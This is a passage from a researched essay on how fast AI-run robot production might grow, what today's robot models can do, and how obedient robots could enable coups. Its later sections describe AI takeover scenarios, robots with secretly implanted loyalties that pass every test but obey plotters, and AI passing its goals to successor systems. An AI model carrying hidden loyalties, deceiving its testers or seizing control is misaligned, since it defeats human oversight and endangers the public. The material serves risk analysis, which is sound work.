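The first three doublings take three years and bring the total to 32 million. The next three take 18 months and bring it to 256 million. After 18 doublings, which take about 5.9 years, there are roughly 1 trillion robots, or more than 100 per person. The next doubling takes less than six days. The table shows how much these figures depend on the assumed rate of learning.

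| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time to reach about 1 trillion robots | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 5.7 days |
| 5 | 9.1 years | 46 days |
| No learning at all | 18 years | 1 year |

The first row can't hold for long, because no factory will build a trillion robots in two minutes. None of the rows with learning can hold forever. The series 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which earlier limited the gains of Good's self-improving machines, here limits the total time the doublings take. With three doublings per halving, that total never reaches six years, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore predicts infinitely many robots within six years, so something physical has to stop the growth before then.

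The starting number of robots has little effect on the formula's result. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Starting with 16,000 robots instead of 4 million would delay the trillionth robot by only about four weeks. The initial doubling time matters much more. If it were two years, every time in the table would double, and the middle case would take nearly 12 years.

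Some of the curves borrowed from other industries count units produced, but those for chips and the whole economy count cumulative spending on research, so using them for robots assumes that research doubles whenever the robot population does. Davidson and Hadshar think this assumption is roughly reasonable. The other industries also had years between doublings to find out what went wrong. If the robot population doubled every week, a bearing that fails after two years would be in nearly all the robots on Earth before anyone could learn from the failure. A superintelligence might learn more from each robot it built. If it learned ten times as much, it would reach any given cost about three doublings sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily keep learning faster after that.

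### Can a whole supply chain copy itself?

Davidson and Hadshar admit that their fastest estimates consider robots but not the other things an economy needs, such as factories, machines and infrastructure. If robots could double in a week but power stations took two years to double, the power stations would limit growth.

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries to include all of it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for instance, needs certain amounts of ore, electricity and machining for each tonne of metal. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips and asks how fast the whole system could grow if none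 of its output went to consumption.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum. In symbols, it is the largest growth rate *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies

*x = Ax + Dx + gKx*

Here *x* is the list of what each industry produces in a year, *Ax* is the materials the industries use up, *Dx* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the extra equipment needed to grow at rate *g*. If any industry produces too little, the others can't keep growing at that rate.

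A hypothetical economy with only one product shows why robots could multiply much faster than today's economy grows. Suppose 100 machines make 80 new ones a year, after accounting for materials, while 10 wear out. If the owners reinvest everything, they have 170 machines at the end of the year. If people consume four-fifths of the output, roughly the share Binder says they consume now, only 16 new machines are added and the total is 106. Today there is little point in building more machines than people can staff. Robots would remove that limit, so growth would jump even without further inventions.

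For the real economy, Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly matter. If people kept half the output for themselves, doubling would take 20 months. The third part of his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, considers cheaper, shorter-lived factories and production methods that use more labour, since robots would make labour cheap. It estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. If that is right, Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a year is too slow.

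This is much better evidence than the value of a typical factory's output, though it isn't entirely independent, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their preferred method. The calculation also assumes that AI can do every job in the chain. Binder replies that a few tasks AI couldn't do would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had left the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That works if the task is sweeping floors, but a displaced lorry driver might need years of training to repair the machines that etch chips. Lee's worry about knowledge that specialists have never written down applies here too.

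Today's economy also couldn't begin growing at that rate, because too much of it goes to services such as haircuts and too little to making machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, because everyone would be bidding for the same machinery and construction workers.

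### Minerals, energy, land and permits

Davidson and Hadshar think raw materials probably won't stop the growth. They argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, since people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and got better at mining, and that forecasts of an essential resource running out have often been wrong. They also note that the human body, a capable machine, is made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. If robots could be made from equally common materials, energy would be the limit.

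The historical record is a weaker guide than it looks. Modern economies have grown by a few per cent a year, which leaves decades to find a substitute for a scarce metal, but if the number of robots doubled every year, there would be only months. And for most of history before modern growth, the amount of land did limit the population.

Binder answers the point about minerals more directly, arguing that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow the rest. But individual metals could still be scarce. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, and gold is important in electronics. Robot joints also use strong neodymium magnets. Index.vn's *NdFeB magnets could become a bottleneck in mass production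 of humanoid robots* cites an estimate by Adamas Intelligence that making hundreds of millions of robots a year would require up to 186 times today's capacity for this material. The figure is second-hand, but it suggests that particular components may run short well before ore in general.

Energy is a firmer limit. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, uses about 300 watts, so a trillion of them would need 300 terawatts, roughly 15 times the rate at which people now use energy from all sources. Solar panels that turned a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover an area at least the size of India to run the robots, and more to power the mines and steelworks. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoid robots if each were as efficient as a human body and together they used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The same panels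 would then have to cover a quarter of the Earth's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land. Fusion power might need less land, but producing much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet too hot for people to live on.

Energy also affects the speed of growth. A solar panel takes about a year to collect the energy used to make it, so an economy running on today's panels could not double every week. Faster growth on solar power is physically possible, since duckweed grows on sunlight and doubles within days. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. If the economy then switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

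Construction time is the strongest objection to the example with a trillion robots. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In the example, the doubling time falls to three months after four and a half years, when there are 256 million robots. Builders would then have to finish factories in less than half the time of today's fastest projects, and keep halving that time. Robots could speed up construction by working through the night, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set.

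Governments could slow the growth further by refusing permits. Davidson and Hadshar say that none of their stages is inevitable and that people may choose to stop. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues for roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. He doubts that a ban could last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours, and every other country would have to keep refusing them despite that.

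### The first billion robots

All these growth rates assume that capable robots already exist in large numbers. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated how fast the world could build them in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, first published in January 2025. Carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War, and he suggests they could switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so even if half the capacity were lost in the conversion, the factories could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

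Demand would depend on the price. Todd starts from a price of $100,000 per robot and production of 10,000 robots a year. If costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as they have for solar power, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price to about $10,000. The price could eventually fall to $1,000 or $2,000, because a robot needs only about a tenth of a car's materials. Todd thinks running costs would drop below $1 an hour. He says this applies only to robots that can truly replace human workers.

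The weak point in Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year is that he counts in kilograms. Much of a car is pressed steel, while a humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present supply of reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Todd's billion would take 2,000 times as many. They also estimate that a humanoid factory could produce 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 vehicles that car plants produce. At that rate, converting every car factory in the world would yield around 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Their estimate rests on the targets of one American factory that now makes a few hundred robots a year, so output per square foot could improve a lot. Todd asks readers who know about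 manufacturing to tell him how feasible the conversion is, and says that reaching a billion a year would probably take much longer without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if production doubles annually.

Denain and Rivière look at how fast production grew when demand suddenly jumped in the past. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to go from almost nothing to a full industry, even with government funding. From such cases, and assuming that demand for robots takes off at the end of 2027, they think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly feasible, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, factories make a million a month two years earlier. But Denain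 and Rivière assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots, because these would matter only after many capable robots were already at work.

No one knows how much difference superintelligent managers would make. Todd thinks they could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than people ever have. Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum version of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Banks expect much slower growth. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of just over a billion humanoids in existence by 2050.

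In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He compares them to driverless taxis, which now work but still need years of factory building and regulatory approval before they can replace most taxis with drivers. If Lee is right, there would be a decade or more in which robots were clearly able to replace people but too scarce to do so everywhere. Growth could still become explosive after that.

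## How far are robots from doing what the scenarios require?

The growth calculations above assume robots that can do any physical job a person can do. As of late 2026, nobody sells such a robot. The best machines fold laundry, pack orders and make espresso, usually with a person on call, and most new humanoids are used for entertainment or to collect training data.

The scenarios require much more. In *AI 2027*, robots have made human workers obsolete by 2030, and Cotra's self-sufficient AI must keep its power stations and chip plants running after everyone has died. A robot doing that work would need hands sensitive enough to feel that a bolt has gone in crooked. It would have to work for weeks without human help and repair equipment it had not been trained on, since many parts in an old power station no longer match the manual. While people were still the buyers, it would also have to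 cost less than the labour it replaced. Other robots would have to build it, or production would stop once there were no human assemblers left.

### From a camera image to a movement

An ordinary factory robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on images, text and robot movements to turn camera images and an instruction into actions. The most common kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA). *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that develops AI for many kinds of robot.

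Suppose someone tells their two-armed robot to clean the kitchen.

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images, along with a few earlier frames taken a second apart. Sensors report the position of every joint.
2. A language model breaks the instruction into smaller ones, such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The picture supplies details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. The robot can also work without it.
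4. A network with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) combines all this. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them, in five passes, into 50 movement commands.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new set based on fresh images. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so they get a new plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

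Training is mostly imitation. Developers adjust the parameters so that the movements in their recordings become as probable as possible. In symbols, they maximise the average of

*log π(a | o, C)*

Here *a* is the next stretch of movement, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, and *C* is the context, which includes the instruction. The formula doesn't reward opening the fridge, so the network learns to copy clumsy recordings too. Ai and colleagues address this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The network can then learn from bad attempts without copying them, because the prompt for real work always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

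They do this because recordings of robots are scarce. The internet already had plenty of text for training chatbots, but it had no similar supply of recorded joint angles for everyday tasks such as opening a fridge. Someone usually has to steer a robot through the task, so an hour of data takes an hour of labour. A recording from one robot also works poorly for another with longer arms or a differently shaped gripper. Ai and colleagues therefore add pictures and text from the web, videos of people doing tasks, and recordings of earlier models' attempts.

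### What trained robots can do

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 itself, so the results are company claims. The single general model did about as well at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes as earlier models the company had tuned for one task each. It was faster at building boxes and folding the harder laundry. All these tasks were in the training data.

Ai and colleagues also tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its two predecessors had. They had it fold a T-shirt with a pair of longer, heavier arms, although they had no recordings of those arms doing laundry. It matched expert human operators who were steering the arms through the task for the first time.

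The test closest to handling unfamiliar equipment involved an air fryer. The robot could load a sweet potato into it if a person talked it through the steps. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can...*, an early attempt succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, but success rose to 95 per cent after the researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions. The robot could already make the necessary movements but needed the right instructions. Once a person has coached the robot through a task, the company can train a language model to give the same instructions, and a clever enough AI might not need a human coach. Finding out why a turbine is vibrating would still be much harder than loading an air fryer.

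These robots also gripped with two parallel jaws instead of fingers. The jaws can handle a shirt collar but can't turn a small screw the way a finger and thumb can.

The best figures for unattended work come from customers' premises, though Physical Intelligence supplied them itself. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that an earlier model, π0.6, ran a laundry robot autonomously 92 per cent of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The remaining 8 per cent comes to about 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. One customer, quoted by Physical Intelligence, says the model has made its "remote intervention team" less tired. This arrangement may suit a laundry, since one remote helper could perhaps look after several robots, but it fails Cotra's test, in which there are no remote helpers left.

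Long jobs are harder still because errors add up. If a repair has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. Mistakes in laundry are often easy to fix, since a robot can pick up a dropped towel, but stripping a screw thread makes a repair harder. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. This was a notable advance in robotics, but it is still far from working alone in a power station for a month.

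### General AI models at the controls

A superintelligence that took over the world's robots might begin as a general model with no special training in robotics. Researchers have tried connecting such models to robots in several experiments.

Google DeepMind and Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, already use a language model to plan and a VLA to carry out the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical work. The robot was a small wheeled base with cameras and no arms, so it could not fail by mishandling objects. Six language models each used it to attempt a set of butter-delivery tasks, five times per task. Three people also steered the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

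| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in hops of up to 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery in 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

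The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent, against 95 per cent for the people. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37 per cent, a difference of one run out of 30, so the ranking means little, but the gap between the models and the people is much too large to be chance. Google's version of Gemini for robots scored only 27 per cent, which suggests that extra training on physical reasoning hadn't helped with this sort of errand. One model announced that the butter had arrived and left six seconds later. Even the 60 per cent for route planning overstates the models' ability, because they kept aiming straight through walls and sometimes drifted round a corner by luck.

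These models were from 2025, so the scores probably understate what newer ones could do. Two runs of one experiment by Anthropic, which develops Claude, give some idea of the rate of change. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The four who had Claude's help took about half as long as the other four on the tasks that both teams finished. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself.

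*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved Claude's commands. Claude did four of the tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the people who had used Claude and 361 for those who hadn't. Its times varied little over three trials. But these were programming tasks, such as connecting a laptop to the robot dog's camera. Claude could get the dog behind the ball and knock the ball roughly towards home, but it couldn't steer the ball there.

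The comparison is a bit unfair to the employees, who were learning as they went. It still matters for the scenarios, because an AI that needs ten minutes to connect itself to an off-the-shelf machine could use whatever machines it found.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports Anthropic's widest test, in which the company's own models and some rivals controlled several robots, mostly in simulation. When the models had to move an arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of a set of kitchen tasks. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The models did this poorly even though the simulation was paused while they worked out each command. Balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produce one every few seconds.

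The real robot dog did no better indoors, where every model failed to guide it round a loop of office corridors. One model wrongly classified a bin in the dog's path as safely off to the left, and the dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the dog towards the door.

Simple tools helped a great deal. A cursor that measured the distance to any point in the image raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, from 6 to 32 per cent on ten of the arm tasks. All the language models did better when paired with a VLA, but on familiar tasks the pairs did worse than the VLA alone because the language models kept overruling good commands. On three new tasks, the VLA alone always failed, but with Mythos Preview in charge, the pair succeeded at a fair share of them. This result bears most on the scenarios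 because general intelligence made up for what a trained controller had never learned, although only in a simulated kitchen.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the capabilities an AI model acquires when connected to sensors and motors. Berman and colleagues' results suggest that this gain depends heavily on the controller between the model and the motors, so testing a language model by itself can badly underestimate what it could do with a good one. *Position* adds that known faults in language models, such as making things up, may become physical hazards once the model can move something.

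### Where the humanoids go

Manufacturers are shipping many more humanoids than they did a year ago. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Shipments for 2026 had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

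Few of them do the work that the scenarios need. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Producing training data, and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% |

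By that count, about 3,900 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, when more than 5 million ordinary industrial robots were already at work. The total is disputed. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree complains that its rival AgiBot, the market leader, includes robots on wheels in its count.

Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, may be describing much the same market as Counterpoint, though it groups the uses differently. It counted 19,100 shipments over the same months and put "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70 per cent, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Commercial applications include entertainment, such as dancing at a theme park, and Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, factories and warehouses also add up to 70 per cent.

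Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. It had earlier made the bolder forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of installations in 2027, four times the share that factories and warehouses had in the first half of 2026.

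Purchase price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. AgiBot reported revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) for the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It shipped 9,700 humanoids in that period, so revenue was about $31,000 per robot. That is less than a third of the price Davidson and Hadshar assumed, but they assumed a robot that could do far more work than a person. A $31,000 robot is expensive if it works at half a person's speed and someone has to watch it. Upkeep is another unknown, and AgiBot describes long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from building robots.

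Robots that build robots are mostly a plan so far. Counterpoint says Tesla and Figure intend to use robots on their production lines, but each company shipped only 150 to 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). AgiBot's wheeled G2 already works on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. Even if humanoids did all the final assembly of other humanoids, people would still make many of the gears, magnets and chips.

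Market research firms don't expect robot shipments to surge soon. IDC (2026), another of these firms, forecasts about 510,000 shipments in 2030. That is a third of the lowest number that Denain and Rivière call clearly feasible, though they were estimating what factories could make if demand took off, not what customers would buy.

### Why sceptics expect hands to come last

Hans Moravec, whose economic fears Joy took up, noticed in the 1980s that computers could do well at checkers or intelligence tests but could not match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. An AI that can write a robot's software in ten minutes but can't push a beach ball home is a good example. Moravec argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over a very short time, so the abilities people find effortless are the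 ones evolution has refined most.

But the paradox only concerns which abilities come later, not how much later. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published a response, "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics", for which it tuned a model for difficult tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. By the following April, the general π0.7 model nearly matched those specialist models without separate tuning. That is fast progress on the kind of task the paradox is about, although the company chose the tasks and had recordings of them to train on.

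Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity because their makers rely on videos of people at work, and video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Speech recognition advanced rapidly once developers had large amounts of the right kind of data, but nobody has a comparable collection for touch.

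π0.7 is a partial counterexample. It works from camera images and joint positions, without touch sensors, and it still folds shirts and makes espresso. Evidently some useful handwork needs less touch than people use for it. But these are jobs where a camera on the wrist can show what is going on, and cloth doesn't break if the robot grips too hard. Fitting a nut behind a panel, where no camera can reach, would be a much better test of Brooks's argument. A lot of repair work is like that.

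Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have nothing close to that much data to learn from. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, so that the robots can collect data while they do useful work.

### Ways to close the data gap

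Goldberg's gap looks smaller when divided among many robots. If the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 all recorded their movements day and night, they would accumulate 100,000 years of data in under three years. But most of that data would be nearly identical, because robots doing the same job, such as waving at children in theme parks, mostly repeat the same movements. An hour of movement may also teach a network more or less than an hour of reading teaches a language model, and nobody has a reliable way to compare the two.

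Still, there is now evidence that robots can learn from other robots' work. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the recordings of earlier models' attempts and another without the labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Both did worse than the full model on every task compared, with the biggest drop in successes per hour. If the same holds for robots at customers' sites, each generation would help train the next, and the companies with the most robots at work would improve them fastest. So far, though, the recordings have come largely from experiments by π0.7's developer.

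Robots can train in simulation without wear or breakages, but a model that performs well in a simulator may behave differently in the real world. Researchers call this the "reality gap", and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes of accidents. Dexterity matters most for objects such as wet cloth or a sticking jar lid, which are harder to simulate than rigid blocks.

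A third possibility is that AI will do the robotics research. Berman and colleagues tested this on a small scale by giving language models four hours to train walking and balancing controllers in simulation. Newer models generally trained better controllers, but the simulated humanoid still couldn't get up off the floor. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's gains with the robot dog came from general progress, not from a special effort on robotics. If so, models may keep getting better at robotics without such an effort.

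Even a brilliant AI researcher would have to test its ideas on real machines, and itcanthink complains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* about how much time it takes to build and evaluate benchmarks (standard tests) for mobile robots. A shirt-folding test lasts as long as the robot takes to fold the shirt, however fast the AI thinks. The AI could run ten thousand tests at once if it had ten thousand robots, so this route also depends on the size of the fleet. It would learn most slowly about failures that take months to appear, such as worn joints, and a self-sufficient AI would need to understand those best.

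### Harm from robots already in use

Robots that can't run a power station can still injure people. Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into four kinds. The physical risks include accidents and deliberate misuse, which is possible because people can sometimes use prompts to get around a language model's safety rules. A robot might also put a full glass of milk on a sloping table because its model predicts the consequences poorly.

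The informational risks are loss of privacy and misinformation. A household robot threatens privacy more than a fixed security camera does because it follows people from room to room with several cameras and a microphone. Perlo and colleagues list lost jobs, wider inequality and the power that robots would give their owners as economic risks. The social risks they describe include discrimination, unhealthy attachments to machines and confusion about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

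Perlo and colleagues find the law in the United States, the European Union and Britain poorly prepared for these robots. Existing rules for industrial robots and driverless cars cover some of them, but inspectors can't easily certify a machine that acts with little supervision and keeps learning after it passes the test. In the EU, the AI Act and the rules on machinery overlap in confusing ways. The researchers describe an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI, nationally and internationally, apart from a United Nations resolution that started talks on autonomous weapons. They mostly leave out military and police robots.

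For civilian robots, they recommend compulsory testing and certification, more safety research, and clearer rules on liability. Their example is a highly autonomous robot surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The patient would want damages, and the hospital, the robot's maker and the developer of its AI could each blame the other two.

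## Could robots let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation?

A police robot that works as designed could still do terrible harm if it obeyed someone who wanted to cancel an election. Rulers have always needed other people to guard the palace, break up crowds, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. These people can refuse, or do the job slowly and badly, so rulers avoid giving orders that might provoke a refusal. Machines that did the same jobs would remove that restraint, and Wiener's gadget worshipper could then run a country without human subordinates.

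On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens of them. They talked it over in their barracks that night, and the next morning they refused to go out again and some of them shot their commander. By nightfall, tens of thousands of soldiers from other regiments had joined them, and three days later Tsar Nicholas II abdicated. He still had ministers, a treasury and millions of soldiers at the front, but he couldn't find enough people in his own capital who would shoot for him, whereas robots would have gone out again when ordered.

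Soldiers often don't refuse. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government replaced him, and other commanders carried out the order. But the argument depends only on refusal being possible and hard to predict. Suppose a plotter needs 20 commanders, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1 per cent. If robots cut the number to two, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another and mostly prefer to join the winning side, so 1 per cent is too low. Still, a plotter has to tell every commander about the plot, and two are much less likely to reveal it than 20.

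### Coups with obedient machines

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and small groups with AI that nobody else can match. Davidson, who also co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, discussed the report in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

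Making robots openly loyal to one person doesn't require a conspiracy. An army's chain of command already ends with one person, so the simplest way to build a military robot is to make it obey whoever is at the top. If a president then sends the robots to surround parliament, no officer on the spot has to agree. Davidson uses Venezuela as a case study of an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power. Leaders who do this usually need years to fill the courts, ministries and army with loyal people, many of whom turn out to be bad at their jobs. Obedient AI could be both loyal and competent from the start.

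An AI with a secret loyalty seems to serve its owners but serves whoever tampered with its training, who might be a chief executive, a senior engineer or a foreign spy. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, much as Agent-4 builds its own goals into Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. An army might then buy robots that pass every test but obey the plotters when ordered to. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

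Exclusive access matters most if one company or government office gets well ahead of everyone else. It could use its AI to plan a coup, break into military networks and design new weapons, and with robot factories it could build its own army. An army of humanoids would be hard to hide because it would need large factories, but small drones might be easier. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Nobody has built such a swarm. The drones could kill or frighten people, but governing also takes work they couldn't do, such as running ports.

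Better alignment would make these coups easier, so Kokotajlo fears successful alignment as well as failed alignment. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he wrote that if AI companies do learn to control superintelligence, they will have created a new species "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". But once those few people had dismissed their soldiers and officials, they would have nobody left to check that the machines were still obeying them, and the machines could take over before the rulers noticed.

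### Musk's "robot army"

On 22 October 2025, Elon Musk was asked in front of investors in Tesla, the carmaker he runs, what stood in the way of selling Optimus, its humanoid robot. According to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk talked about hands and factories, then asked whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" after building "this enormous robot army". He said he didn't "feel comfortable wielding that robot army" without at least a strong influence over it.

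The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* has "building" where the transcript has "wielding", which makes Musk sound much less military. The transcript contains obvious slips, such as "Optimus b three" for the robot's third version, so "building" may well be right. In Futurism's version, Musk also says he wants "Not control, but a strong influence".

Musk was talking about his stake in Tesla, whose shareholders were about to vote on a pay package worth up to $1 trillion. They approved it that November. He held about 13 per cent of the company and wanted at least 20 per cent, according to The Nightly, or 25 per cent, according to Futurism. He said nothing about soldiers, and he had just told the same investors that humanoid robots have no supply chain and that the hand and forearm were harder to make than the rest of the robot.

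Even so, he had raised a real problem. Tesla updates the software in millions of cars remotely. If it updated its robots the same way, whoever ran the company could change the behaviour of every robot it had sold, unless the law or the robots' design prevented it. It would be odd to let a shareholder vote decide who holds that power.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose power although nobody seizes it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without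 it.

If AI did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Companies and governments would still pursue profit or military strength, and more effectively, but with less reason to look after people. Problems in one system would also spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, could spend the money lobbying against laws that protect workers. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence events at all.

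Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment. People might be richer than they are now, with less crime and better public services, while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. In absolute disempowerment, people would lose basic freedoms or be unable to meet basic needs.

One reason governments might stop listening to their citizens is that they would no longer need their taxes. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits. Norway is an obvious counterexample, though it tests only part of the argument. It was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and still is one, but it has also continued to need taxpayers, teachers and conscripts.

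Security forces are another check on a government. They can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or ignore particular orders, so it has reason not to mistreat the people its soldiers come from. Kulveit and colleagues think autonomous military units would weaken this check, and that AI surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it puts any pressure on the government.

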